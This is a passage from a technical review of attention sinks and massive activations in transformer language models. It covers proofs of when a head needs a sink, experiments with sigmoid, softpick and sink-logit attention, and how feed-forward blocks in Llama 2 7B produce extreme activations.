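Súkeník and colleagues also prove a result that does not depend on Ran-Milo's task. It applies to models that minimise their loss plus a penalty on weight size, and it assumes that the start marker's value vector is zero. A head that gives the marker all its attention for some tokens outputs zero at those tokens. Its output must be nonzero at some other tokens, since otherwise setting the head's matrices to zero would reduce the penalty without changing the loss.

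The converse, that a zero output requires full weight on the marker, holds under two conditions. The head's outputs must span as many dimensions as its inputs, so that the value map sends no nonzero input to zero. The token vectors in each sequence must also either be linearly independent or lie in a strict half-space (all have a positive component along some common direction), so that no average of them can be zero.

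The half-space condition appears realistic. In GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, Súkeník and colleagues compared the first token's vector with those of 256 later tokens in texts from four datasets. In the middle layers, its cosine similarity with each later token's vector was negative, so the later tokens' vectors all have a positive component in the direction opposite to the first token's.

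They report that pretrained models also meet the other condition, but this condition cannot hold exactly across all the inputs of a real head. In Llama 2 7B, a head's value vectors have 128 entries and the residual stream has 4,096, so every head discards most directions in the residual stream.

A head needs a sink only if it must pass on the content of the same tokens for which it must sometimes output zero. For example, a head that only copies names can use a value map that sends all other tokens to zero. A query with nothing to copy can then spread its weight over any tokens that are not names, so no single token has to dominate.

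### What remains open

Ran-Milo expects similar theorems for related tasks, such as retrieving one marked token, but leaves open which tasks in general make a sink necessary. It is also unclear how often heads in trained models perform such tasks. Súkeník and colleagues found that 16% of heads in GPT-2, 13% in Llama 3.1 8B and 21% in Gemma 7B put at least 60% of their weight on the first token and the immediately preceding token combined, with at least 10% on each. This pattern fits a head that sometimes copies the previous token and sometimes does nothing, though attention weights alone do not show what the head outputs.

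They also object to the assumption in Ran-Milo's proof that any pair of tokens that can occur somewhere in a sequence can also occur, unchanged, at positions 2 and 3. In a real model, a token's vector usually carries information about its position, so the same vectors might never appear at those positions.

The theorems also require a small worst-case error, whereas training minimises the average error. A head can leave more weight on other tokens if its output can be moderate where zero would be best. The proofs do not involve massive activations. The start marker's input vector has length 1, and the query and key matrices can produce the whole logit gap.

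### Why the dominant token's value vector must be short

In Ran-Milo's task, the causal mask forces the first value vector to be short, and Súkeník and colleagues assume that it is zero. Fesser and colleagues derive the short value vector from the head's output instead, so their lemma applies to a sink at any position. Suppose token s is an ε-sink for some set of queries, the head's output at those queries has length at most δ, and the longest value vector has length V. Then

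‖vₛ‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

The sink's contribution equals the head's output minus the contributions of all the other tokens, so its length is at most δ + εV. Dividing by the sink's weight, which is at least 1 − ε, gives the bound. If the sink has all the weight and the output is exactly zero, its value vector must be zero.

With V = 1 and δ = 0.01, a sink with 99% of the weight has a value vector no longer than 0.02. At 70% the limit is 0.44, and at 50% or below the lemma imposes no restriction. The sink ratio of Gu and colleagues counts heads that give the first token as little as 30% on average, so the lemma may impose no restriction on many of them.

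The lemma also does not rule out zero outputs without a sink. In a small experiment, however, Fesser and colleagues trained a single head to output zero for random tokens on one side of a fixed plane and to reproduce those on the other side. In every run they tested, the head learned a sink with a value vector close to zero, rather than a pattern in which longer value vectors cancelled.

### Oversmoothing and the cost of alternatives

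Another proposed reason for dominant tokens is that they prevent oversmoothing, in which repeated averaging makes all the token vectors alike. Súkeník and colleagues analyse this by moving gradually from a head in which each token attends only to itself to one that spreads its weight evenly. Let d be the difference between two normalised token vectors, W the head's value and output map, and b the size of the residual-stream vectors relative to the normalised ones. Under simplifying assumptions about how token vectors vary, they show that spreading the attention makes tokens

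- more alike if the average of dᵀWd is positive;
- less alike if the average of b·dᵀWd + ‖Wd‖² is negative.

A suitable W can therefore counteract the averaging. In the pretrained models measured, roughly half the heads met the first condition and few met the second. Making attention uniform in Llama 3 8B also made tokens substantially more similar to each other.

This gives heads a reason to concentrate their attention, but no reason to choose a shared token, because a head in which every token attends only to itself also mixes nothing. Between 0.6% and 9.5% of heads in three models put at least 40% of their weight on this diagonal pattern.

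Súkeník and colleagues argue that sinks are more common because they incur a smaller penalty under weight decay, which penalises large weights. For n tokens with mutually perpendicular vectors, the query–key matrix for a sink needs only one nonzero singular value, and the penalty is proportional to √n. Making each token attend to itself takes n equal singular values, and the penalty is proportional to n. With 1,024 tokens, the penalty for the sink is 32 times smaller.

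They prove a similar advantage for a copying task with suitable position vectors, where the resources needed grow like log n for the sink and like n for the diagonal pattern. In single blocks trained on this task, they grew roughly as n^0.09 and n^0.94 beyond 100 tokens. But if the update that a token gets from attending to itself is useful, the diagonal pattern saves work in the feed-forward block and can need fewer resources than the sink.

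### How training produces a sink

The necessity proofs establish what properties an accurately trained model must have, but not how training produces them. Guo and colleagues studied this process in a toy task with 64 characters. After most characters, the next one is random, with probabilities based on Shakespeare's text. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character repeats the one before the trigger.

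In a transformer with one layer and one head, the feed-forward block learned the character statistics and the head learned to copy. At non-trigger characters, the head gave most of its weight to the start marker, whose value vector was the shortest. After 1,000 steps, the model had almost fully learned both parts of the task, but the marker's logit kept rising and its value vector kept shrinking. The marker's residual-stream vector did not become unusually long, so this sink formed without massive activations.

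To explain the continued change, Guo and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the feed-forward block already predicts perfectly after non-trigger characters. Only the marker's logit z and value vector v can change. The head's output adds directly to the scores for the 64 possible next characters. Adding the same number to every score does not affect the prediction, so a value vector with equal entries is as harmless as a zero vector.

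If v has equal entries and stays fixed, they prove that gradient descent with very small steps gives

z(t) = ½ ln t + a bounded term

The logit grows as slowly as in the earlier zero-update example. If z is instead fixed at a large value, the entries of v all converge to values close to their starting average. If v starts out random, its length shrinks by a factor of about eight (the square root of 64).

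Guo and colleagues call the combination mutual reinforcement. When the marker's value vector is harmless, the model benefits from putting more attention weight on the marker, and that extra weight increases the pressure to make the value vector harmless. They predicted that ReLU attention would break this cycle. In their test, a ReLU model learned the task within about 200 steps without the marker's logit rising or its value vector shrinking.

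However, each proof holds one of the two quantities fixed, so the proofs do not establish that a strong sink must form when both change together. Guo and colleagues show that the loss can reach its minimum at any value of z, because some v exactly cancels what the other tokens contribute. Their trained models nevertheless ended with large logits, likely because the simplified model assumes the same count of each character before every query. In real sequences these counts vary, so no single v can cancel the other tokens' contributions for every query, and a larger logit reduces the remaining error.

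Training checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, show a similar pattern. In layer 24, the combined attention weight on the first token and the full stop quickly rose above 90%. Their value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the first token's lead in logits grew. This evidence comes from one short prompt, and Guo and colleagues consider the match with logarithmic growth inconclusive.

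A theorem in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) applies to the second half of the cycle and describes how gradients add up at a dominant token's value vector. If the gradient at each query is a shared component μ plus noise, the expected squared gradient at the value vector includes a term m²‖μ‖², where m is the total weight the token receives from all queries. This term is nearly a million times larger for a token with m = 990 than for the average token, which has m = 1. The theorem covers the gradient's size but not its direction, so it explains why the value vector changes quickly but not why it shrinks.

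*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a matching pattern in training checkpoints. Large value gradients for the first token appeared in the middle and late layers, where the first-token sink also formed, and a gate on the heads' output weakened both. The two appeared together, so the checkpoints do not show which caused the other.

Training can also produce a sink that the task does not require. Varre and colleagues extend their analysis to a full attention matrix in which every position has the same target vector, and training can again favour a single token. A sink in a trained model therefore does not by itself show that the head's task required one.

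## Experiments on when dominance appears: normalisation, head size and training

To find out what sinks depend on, researchers have changed one part of a model at a time, trained it from scratch and counted the sinks. Gu and colleagues did this with a series of small language models. Their standard model had 10 layers, 8 heads per layer and about 60 million parameters outside the embedding tables. They trained it for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. It had a sink ratio of 18.2%, measured on 100 sequences, and a validation loss of 3.73. The ratio is far below Llama 2 7B's 92.5%, so a change to the model can visibly raise or lower it.

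### Weights that need not sum to one

With a general score function s and divisor Zᵢ, a head's output is

oᵢ = (1/Zᵢ) Σⱼ s(zᵢⱼ) vⱼ

In softmax, s is the exponential and Zᵢ is the sum of the scores. Setting Zᵢ = 1 removes the division, so each token's weight depends only on its own logit. The exponential tends to explode without the division, so Gu and colleagues used functions that grow more slowly. These included the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which stays between 0 and 1, and "ELU plus one", which equals e^z for negative z and z + 1 for positive z.

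These weights have no fixed total, so the researchers divided each weight by the sum, but only when measuring the sink ratio. The ratio therefore still shows whether the first token gets a large share compared with the others.

| Score | Divided by the sum | Sink ratio (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | yes | 18.2 | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | no | 0.4 | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid | yes | 30.2 | 3.74 |
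| ELU plus one | no | 0.8 | 3.69 |
| Plain dot product | no | 0.0 | 3.99 |

The two sigmoid models are the most informative pair, because they differ only in normalisation. With normalisation, 30.2% of heads had a first-token sink, so sinks can form without the exponential. Almost no heads had one without normalisation, and the sink ratio stayed between 0.2% and 0.8% across several learning rates and weight-decay settings.

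A sigmoid head, like one using Miller's modified softmax, can output almost nothing by lowering all its logits, so no token has to dominate.

Dot-product weights can be negative, so value vectors can cancel without attention concentrating on a few tokens. Gu and colleagues also tried a version that passes queries and keys through a small network before the dot product, then divides the results by the larger of 1 and the absolute value of their sum. Its sink ratio was 0.2%. This suggests that sinks depend on the weights being non-negative as well as on their fixed total, as Súkeník and colleagues assume in their proof. The evidence is weaker than for the sigmoid pair, because this division does not always fix the total and the loss was higher, at 3.85.

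At 1 billion parameters, the softmax model had a sink ratio of 45.1%, compared with 2.5% for the sigmoid model without normalisation. The sigmoid model's loss was slightly worse, at 3.10 against 3.07. Gu and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on about 200,000 conversations and saw no instability in either.

An and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2, training it for 50,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens. Their sigmoid attention adds a fixed bias b to each logit:

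Aᵢⱼ = σ(zᵢⱼ + b)

The bias matters because the weights no longer have a fixed total. With b = 0 and logits near zero, 1,000 keys would each get a weight of 0.5, for a total of 500. A bias of −7 reduces the total to about 0.9. The trained model had no extreme activations, which An and colleagues take as support for softmax normalisation being a primary cause of them. They did not report a sink ratio, and their test both changes the score function and removes the division. The normalised sigmoid model of Gu and colleagues separates these two changes.

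The total of the attention weights also appears to matter. When Gu and colleagues made the softmax weights sum to 2, the sink ratio rose to 29.1%, and when the weights summed to 0.1 it fell to 3.6%. Multiplying all the weights by 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying the value matrix by 0.1. The head can still compute the same outputs, so the lower ratio does not show that a head with less weight to distribute has less need of a sink. Gu and colleagues show that the change is equivalent to a different starting size and learning rate for the value matrix. Training choices can therefore change the sink ratio several-fold without changing the functions the model can represent.

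### Giving the weight somewhere else to go

Another approach keeps softmax but offers the head a destination that is not a token. Gu and colleagues gave each head a learned key k* whose value vector is fixed at zero. The weights on the real tokens become

Aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / (exp(qᵢ·k*/√d) + Σₘ exp(zᵢₘ))

In the trained model, 73.3% of heads gave k* more than 30% of their attention, and none gave that much to the first token. The loss was 3.72, practically the same as before. The concentration had moved from the first token to k*, which holds no information. It also appeared in four times as many heads as had a first-token sink in the standard model. Many heads that have no sink in the standard model can apparently use one when it is available from the start of training.

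In a further experiment, the value vector of k* was fixed at nonzero lengths along a single direction. With a length of 5, 44.4% of heads still had a sink on k*. With a length of 20, only 1.5% did, and the first token became a sink in 25.9% of heads. The loss hardly changed. This is good evidence for the zero-update explanation, because attention weight moved back to a real token once attending to k* added something unwanted to the output.

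When only one entry of the key k* was learnable and the rest were zero, 32.2% of heads still had a sink on k*. A single direction is enough for a sink if the head's queries all have a similar component along it.

#### The plus-one softmax and the sink logit

Miller's extra 1 in the denominator is a special case of this design, in which the term exp(qᵢ·k*/√d) is always 1. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a version between the two, a learned number s for each head, called a sink logit:

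Aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / (exp(s) + Σₘ exp(zᵢₘ))

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both Miller's post and the paper by Xiao and colleagues. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), the model applies softmax to the real logits and the extra logit s together, discards the probability that s receives, and, without rescaling the remaining weights, multiplies them by the value vectors. As in Miller's version, lowering all the real logits together shrinks the head's output.

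A learned s makes this easier than a fixed 1 does. Suppose each of 1,000 keys has a logit of −3 for a given query. With the plus-one softmax, only 2% of the weight goes to no token, compared with 75% when s = 5.

Gu and colleagues cite two earlier tests of the plus-one softmax, by Xiao and colleagues and by Kaul and colleagues. Both groups found that it weakened the first-token sink, though Xiao and colleagues noted that sinks could appear on other early tokens instead. According to *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026), the sink logit reportedly made the training of gpt-oss more stable, but it gives only limited control over the resulting weights. Su and colleagues note that MiMo-V2-Flash also has a sink logit.

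The sink logit does not remove every dominant token, since Yang and Song tracked first-token sinks in gpt-oss. This is possibly because s is the same for every query. A learned key can produce higher logits for some queries than for others, but with a sink logit the head has to lower all its real logits whenever it should add nothing. For some heads, using a real token with a suitable key may still be easier.

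### Softpick and its denominator

Softpick changes the softmax formula so that weights can be exactly zero. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

Aᵢⱼ = max(exp(zᵢⱼ) − 1, 0) / Σₘ |exp(zᵢₘ) − 1|

A key with a negative logit gets no weight but still adds to the denominator, so the weights sum to less than one whenever any logit is negative. If all the logits are negative, the head outputs zero.

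*Softpick* tested this in language models with 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The sinks disappeared, and the activations became much less extreme. In the smaller model, their kurtosis fell from 33,510 to 340. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and rises when a few values are far larger than the rest. The largest remaining activations were in the last layer and matched those of the softmax model, probably because that layer has to produce the scores for the whole vocabulary.

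The advantage shrinks in larger models. *Softpick* attributes this to "underscoring", where relevant keys get too little weight in long contexts. Suppose one relevant key has a logit of 5 and 1,000 irrelevant keys have logits of −10. Softmax gives the relevant key 99.97% of the weight. Softpick gives it only 13%, because each irrelevant key adds almost 1 to the denominator. Lowering the irrelevant logits further makes no difference. To give the relevant key more weight, the head must keep the irrelevant logits close to zero or raise the relevant one.

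An obvious remedy is to leave keys with negative logits out of the denominator. Sood, Singh and Bansal (2026) tested this in *Underscoring the Problem*. They split the denominator into D⁺, the sum over keys with positive logits, and D⁻, the sum over the other keys, then separately varied which parts the model used for its output and which it used for gradients.

The original Softpick trains from scratch, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why Softpick Fails at Initialization*. The versions that fail drop or reduce D⁻ when computing the output. At the start of training, logits are about as likely to be negative as positive, so some queries have only negative logits. If the logits are independent, this happens to a query with k keys with probability 2^(−k), which adds up to about one such query per head over a long sequence. For these queries, D⁺ is zero, and so are the output and its gradient.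 Some other queries have a D⁺ just above zero, and dividing by it produces very large gradients.

Sood and colleagues found queries with D⁺ = 0 in all 12 layers of a new 130-million-parameter model, with gradient norms above 10¹². When the output used D⁺ alone, the loss stayed at the level of random guessing. Keeping 11% or 30% of D⁻ made training diverge within 1,000 steps. Setting a minimum value for D⁺ let a 230-million-parameter model start learning, but its loss fluctuated around 4, compared with 2.75 for the stable versions.

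D⁻ thus dilutes the relevant keys but also keeps the denominator away from zero. The only alternative to the original that trained stably uses D⁺ + D⁻ to compute the output but ignores D⁻ when computing gradients. At 230 million parameters, it ended with 23 inactive heads out of 238, against 29 for Softpick. It also found a number hidden in about 1,000 tokens of text in every trial, while Softpick never did. At 130 million parameters, however, Softpick succeeded in 99.8% of trials at this length. Sood and colleagues trained only one model of each type and size, so chance differences between runs may explain some of these results.

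Removing the sum-to-one rule removes the sink, but a Softpick head whose logits are all negative passes on no gradient and may stay inactive.

### A second softmax across layers

If the sum-to-one rule produces sinks, imposing it a second time might produce more of them. Attention residuals, which the developers of the Kimi models proposed in 2026, provide a test. Instead of the usual sum of all earlier outputs, each layer reads a weighted average of them:

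h_ℓ = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ, with Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

Here sᵢ is the output of earlier layer i, s₀ is the initial token vector, and a second softmax computes the weights α separately for each token.

In *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) converted Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4 to this design by continuing their training. In attention maps from three layers of the Llama model, the beginning-of-text marker received more weight than before conversion. Kurtosis rose from about 3 to at least 50 in every layer. The evidence for stronger sinks is visual, and the paper gives no count of heads comparable to the sink ratio. The evidence also comes from converted models rather than models trained with the second softmax from the start.

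Their theory explains how concentration can arise at either level. Suppose one token's value vector has a length of at most c₀, and all the others have a component of at least c₁ along some common direction. If the head's output has length at most δ, with δ < c₁, the weight on the first of these tokens is at least

(c₁ − δ) / (c₀ + c₁)

With c₀ = 0.02, c₁ = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is 97%. Requiring a common direction is a stricter form of the half-space condition that Súkeník and colleagues use. The same bound applies to the weights over layers if one layer's output is close to some reference state and all the others differ from it in a common direction.

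Luo and colleagues' theory does not prove that the second softmax strengthens token sinks. They define a score for harmful concentration and show that it is at least as high with attention residuals, but they assume that each of its three components is at least as high. They also show that the average sink weight across layers, weighted by α, cannot exceed the largest sink weight in any single layer. A stronger sink must therefore come from how the new design affects training.

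They then replaced softmax with the plus-one softmax. The table gives the converted Llama model's perplexity at full precision and with 8-bit weights and activations, as well as its score on RULER, a test of long-context ability where higher scores are better. The original model scored 0.786.

| Version of the converted model | 16-bit perplexity | 8-bit perplexity | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax at both levels | 8.98 | 30.19 | 0.500 |
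| Plus-one softmax at both levels | 9.00 | 9.36 | 0.567 |
| Plus-one at both levels, with coupling | 8.01 | 8.16 | 0.721 |

Using the plus-one softmax only for tokens reduced 8-bit perplexity to 10.42 and average kurtosis to about 3. The first-token sink weakened but remained visible. With coupling, a layer whose heads assign much of their weight to no token also receives less weight from later layers. Coupling produced the weakest sinks in the attention maps.

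The long-context results suggest that extreme activations were not the main problem in the Llama model. The plus-one softmax almost eliminated them but recovered only about a quarter of the lost RULER score. In the Qwen model, it recovered nearly two thirds of the loss. A learned sink logit did slightly better than the plus-one softmax in both models.

### Head size under ordinary softmax

All the models in the rest of this section use ordinary softmax, yet their sink ratios range from almost zero to over 60%. Sun and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each. They count a head towards the sink ratio if any token in the first half of a 64-token sequence gets more than 30% of its attention on average, a slightly broader criterion than Gu and colleagues use. The standard model has 7 billion parameters, with 32 heads of dimension 128 in each layer. Its sink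 ratio is 46.0% and its perplexity is 10.1.

Reducing the head dimension had a large effect:

| Head dimension | Sink ratio, 32 heads (%) | Perplexity | Sink ratio, same total size (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 |
| 16 | 9.8 | 10.8 | 30.8 | 10.4 |
| 32 | 27.9 | 10.5 | 41.1 | 10.3 |
| 64 | 37.7 | 10.3 | 44.1 | 10.2 |
| 128 | 46.0 | 10.1 | 46.0 | 10.1 |

With the number of heads fixed at 32, smaller heads also make the attention block smaller. Sun and colleagues controlled for this by using more heads as they reduced the size of each, up to 512 heads of dimension 8. The sink ratio still fell, though less steeply, and it rose to 52.1% with 16 heads of dimension 256. The number of heads mattered less, since going from 8 to 32 heads of dimension 128 raised the ratio only from 37.1% to 46.0%.

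Sun and colleagues explain this geometrically. The sink's key must be close to the head's queries and well separated from the other keys, and a small head has too few dimensions for both. The limited range of logits may also contribute. If the entries of queries and keys are about 1 in size, a logit cannot exceed about √d, which is 2.8 for d = 8 and 11.3 for d = 128. To get 30% of the weight among 64 keys, a token's logit must exceed the others by about 3.3. Training can make the entries larger, so this is not a strict limit, but they must grow more in a small head to produce the same lead.

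Head size made no consistent difference in the small models of Gu and colleagues. As they reduced the number of heads from 8 to 1, keeping the total width at 768, the sink ratio went from 18.2% to 10.7%, 13.0% and then 19.5%. But their smallest heads already had 96 dimensions, and in the larger models most of the increase occurs below 64.

### Learning rate, weight decay and training length

Sinks appear during training, not at initialisation. In the standard small model, they emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then became more common. In the 7-billion-parameter model, doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens raised the sink ratio from 46.0% to 63.3% and improved perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5.

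Higher learning rates also produce more sinks, up to a point. In the large model, the sink ratio rose from 18.6% at a rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 51.5% at 6 × 10⁻⁴, then fell to 39.2% at twice that rate. Perplexity was also best at 6 × 10⁻⁴. When Sun and colleagues made Adam's running estimate of gradient size cover many more steps (β₂ = 0.999 instead of 0.95), the sink ratio dropped to 20.9% and perplexity rose to 10.7.

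From such results, they conclude that the sink ratio reliably indicates how well optimisation is going, but two comparisons count against this. When they kept the learning rate constant instead of reducing it over time, the sink ratio rose to 56.8% but perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7. Gu and colleagues trained one small model for 80,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and another for 20,000 steps at 8 × 10⁻⁴. The model trained at the lower rate had the lower loss, 3.67 against 3.70, but a sink ratio of only 6.3%, against 32.2%. Softmax models can therefore reach similar losses with very different sink ratios.

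Weight decay encourages sinks but is not necessary for them. Without it, the sink ratio was 33.8% in the large model and 15.2% in the small one, compared with 46.0% and 18.2% at the usual setting of 0.1. In the small model, the ratio reached 41.1% at a weight decay of 0.5, with a somewhat higher loss of 3.80. At 5.0, the model barely learned and had no sinks. Súkeník and colleagues argue that sinks incur little penalty under weight decay, which may explain the increase but not the sinks that form without weight decay.

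### Training data and context length

The small model's sink ratio stayed below 1% when it trained for the same number of steps on repeated passes over only 50 or 100 million tokens. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data, not to overfitting. The two are hard to separate because these models began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when sinks normally appear.

The training data also affects which token becomes the sink. When Gu and colleagues put the same fixed token in second place in every training sequence, 69.0% of heads had a sink on that token and none had one on the first. Fixing the third token instead gave 69.6%. Replacing the first token with a random one during training raised its sink ratio to 27.0%, and when the first two tokens were both random, the sink mostly moved to the second. In GPT2-XL, swapping the learned position vectors of the first and fifth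 tokens moved the sink to the fifth. The first position is thus a convenient place for a sink, but training can produce one on another token that is easy to distinguish.

Sun and colleagues found that context length strongly affected the sink ratio. They computed the training loss only at positions within a chosen range. The sink ratio was 42.1% with a range of 1 to 256 and 46.0% with a range of 1 to 4,096. It fell to 13.0% when they left out the first 1,023 positions, with perplexity unchanged at 10.1. With a range of 2,048 to 6,144, the sink ratio was 5.8% and perplexity was 10.0.

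They interpret sinks as a way for heads to ignore distant text when only nearby words are useful, which the model learns mainly from short contexts. However, they report measuring the sink ratio on 64-token sequences throughout, and these models had no training loss at such early positions. The low ratios may partly reflect how the models behave at those positions, and sinks could be more common at the lengths where the loss was applied.

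A related experiment by Gu and colleagues limited each token's attention to a window of recent tokens. When the window was large, sinks formed on the first token of the text but not on the earliest token in each later window. Small windows prevented sinks from forming.

Many other design choices made little difference to whether sinks appeared. Gu and colleagues found sinks with every position encoding they tried, with no position encoding (a sink ratio of 20.4%), with six feed-forward designs (13.9% to 18.2%), and with normalisation after each block instead of before it (13.5%). Sinks also appeared in Jamba, which has mostly Mamba layers, with a sink ratio of 88% in the heads of its few softmax attention layers.

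### Conditions for the causal claim

The sigmoid comparison is evidence that the sum-to-one rule helps cause sinks, since dividing the weights by their sum in otherwise identical models raised the sink ratio from 0.4% to 30.2%. But the rule is not sufficient, because softmax models with heads of dimension 8, very little training data or small attention windows have few sinks or none.

The claim therefore holds only under several conditions. The weights must be non-negative and have a fixed total over the real tokens, with no learned key or similar term to absorb them. The heads must be large enough to separate one key from the rest, and training must be long and fast enough for that separation to develop. Ignoring most of the text must also be useful at some positions, as seems to be the case in short contexts. Even when these conditions are met, the number of sinks depends heavily on the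 optimiser settings, and a model can reach a similar loss with far fewer sinks.

The experiments compared softmax directly with undivided sigmoid attention only in models of up to 1 billion parameters. At that size, removing the division raised the loss by 0.03. The 7-billion-parameter experiments kept softmax, so they show what changes the number of sinks under softmax but do not test the effect of removing the division.

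## How very large activations arise, and whether dominance needs them

In most trained language models, the tokens that dominate attention also have massive activations. An and colleagues traced this connection in Llama 2 7B, starting from the model's weights.

### From weights to attention in Llama 2 7B

An and colleagues ran 100 sequences of 2,048 tokens through the model and looked for outliers, which they define as values more than 1,000 times the average. They found outliers in the weights, activations and attention, and describe a three-stage life cycle.

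1. In the second layer, the feed-forward block's first two matrices contain some unusually large weights. For the first token and for tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, these weights produce extreme values, which SwiGLU's multiplication enlarges to as much as a thousand times the average. Large weights in the block's final matrix then write the result mainly into entries 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream.
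2. In the third layer, queries and keys line up in two of their 128 entries, numbers 58 and 122. This gives the tokens with massive activations high logits and most of the attention. Their value vectors are short.
3. In the last layers, blocks add values of the opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations. The attention outliers weaken too, and some heads in the final layer have none.

Llama models rotate queries and keys according to position, and in the Hugging Face implementation, entries 58 and 122 form one rotating pair. This pair turns by about half a radian over 2,048 tokens, so how well a query and key match in these entries depends little on how far apart the tokens are.

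An and colleagues also measured how often the outliers coincide. The large weights and the massive activations always involved the same entries of the residual stream. The tokens with extreme values inside the feed-forward block were also always the ones with massive activations in the residual stream. For each attention head, they calculated the share of tokens with massive activations that were also attention outliers. This share averaged 95% over all samples and heads.

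The 95% figure has two weaknesses. A dominant token without massive activations would not lower it, because the calculation starts from the tokens that have them. The threshold for attention is also unclear. Each query's weights sum to 1, so with 2,048 queries the average token receives a total of 1. An outlier would then need a total above 1,000, about half of all the attention. Two tokens could both qualify only if they split nearly all the attention almost equally. Llama 2 7B usually has massive activations on two tokens, so the 95% figure probably uses a looser threshold.

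Sun, Chen and colleagues found the same order of events in this model. Attention became concentrated in layer 3, just after massive activations appeared in the output of layer 2. From then on, many logits between ordinary tokens were negative, while logits for the keys of tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. Attention therefore concentrates on the dominant tokens mainly because the logits for other tokens are so low.

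### Feed-forward blocks as amplifiers

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace massive activations to one or two early feed-forward blocks in the Llama and Qwen models they examined. A single block produces them in Llama 2 7B (layer 2), Llama 2 13B (layer 4) and Qwen3 8B (layer 7). The middle blocks add values typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the affected entries, so the massive activations stay nearly constant until one or a few late blocks cancel them. An and colleagues describe this cancellation as gradual, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute it to one block in layer 31 of Llama 2 7B.

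For a normalised input h, a SwiGLU block computes

y = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h), with SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. When x is large and positive, SiLU(x) is almost equal to x. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, SiLU leaves the intermediate vectors of tokens with massive activations nearly unchanged. Without SiLU, each output entry is a sum of products of two linear functions of h, which makes it a quadratic form:

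yₖ ≈ hᵀSₖh

For the entries with massive activations, one eigenvalue λₖ of the matrix Sₖ is far larger than the rest, so

yₖ ≈ λₖ (s·h)²

where s is the matching eigenvector, with length 1. The normalised input has length √n, so (s·h)² is n times the squared cosine of the angle between s and h. In Llama 2 7B, n is 4,096. A token that points exactly along s gets a value of 4,096, while one that points in a random direction gets about 1 on average.

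The affected entries have nearly the same s, so they become large together, in fixed proportions, and only for the few tokens that point in this direction.

Mao and colleagues correct part of this account. They tested six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that SiLU left the intermediate vectors nearly unchanged in only one. They also found that a single entry of the feed-forward block's input controls whether massive activations appear. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is entry 894. In one random five-token sequence, its value was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 for the other four.

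To test whether this entry is the trigger, they gave the block random inputs drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Massive activations appeared in the output when they swapped the largest number into entry 894, but not when they swapped it into entry 0 or entry 1742.

Mao and colleagues also prove that the output still grows quadratically. As one input entry x grows, SiLU passes on some intermediate values almost unchanged and reduces the others to nearly zero, depending on the sign of their gate weights. The output approaches x² times a fixed vector. For entry 894, nearly all of that vector comes from one column of W_down. The square of 8.8 is about 73 times the square of 1.03, the next-highest token's value, so a moderate difference in the input becomes a very large one in the output.

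The normalisation before the block helps to produce this moderate difference. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces massive activations to one layer, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. There, RMSNorm's learned factors enlarge the first token's vector much more than those of other tokens, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it further. Attention sinks appear in the next layer.

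### Why the first token and some full stops

To produce massive activations, the first token's vector must point in a direction that the amplifier boosts, whatever word the token is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out that the first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of 1. The attention block therefore multiplies its normalised vector by the same matrix in every text. Training can shape this matrix so that it turns almost any first token towards s. The exceptions are mainly rare characters whose embedding vectors have barely changed from their random starting values.

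Something similar can happen to full stops and newlines. Their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as RMSNorm's learned factors, so their normalised vectors are unusually long. As a result, each of these tokens attends mostly to itself in several early-layer heads, which has nearly the same effect as having no earlier tokens to attend to.

This account does not explain why only the first full stop or newline develops massive activations in Llama 2 7B. An and colleagues found that the attention outliers in "Summer is warm! Winter is cold. Spring is good." were "Summer" and the first full stop. When they changed that full stop to an exclamation mark, the second outlier moved to the remaining full stop. A full stop's role therefore depends on the tokens before it as well as on its own embedding.

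### How RMSNorm produces an almost constant key

Attention blocks receive the vector after normalisation, so their inputs never reach the thousands. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the two largest activations in Llama 2 7B over 100 sequences and found averages of 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. RMSNorm scales these averages to about 55 and −32, before applying its learned factors, and shrinks all the other entries almost to zero.

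Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that the amplifying block makes different tokens with massive activations nearly identical. Their vectors vary before the block, but afterwards their cosine similarity is close to 1. The key of any such token is about 55 times one row of the key matrix minus 32 times another. Other tokens usually have small values in the two entries that multiply these rows, so training can adjust the rows with little effect on other keys.

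The same reasoning applies to value vectors. If the two matching rows of the value matrix are small or nearly cancel, every token with massive activations has a short value vector in that head. Such a token then works much like the learned key with a zero value vector that Gu and colleagues added to each head.

Whether a head has a sink depends on whether the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to this constant key than to the other keys.

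### A wide logit gap without huge activations

One of 1,000 keys gets 99% of the weight when its logit is about 11.5 above the others, and this gap does not require large entries in the queries or keys. A head with 128 entries per query and key can nearly reach it when those entries are about 1 in size. Training can make up the rest by making the entries slightly larger or the other logits negative.

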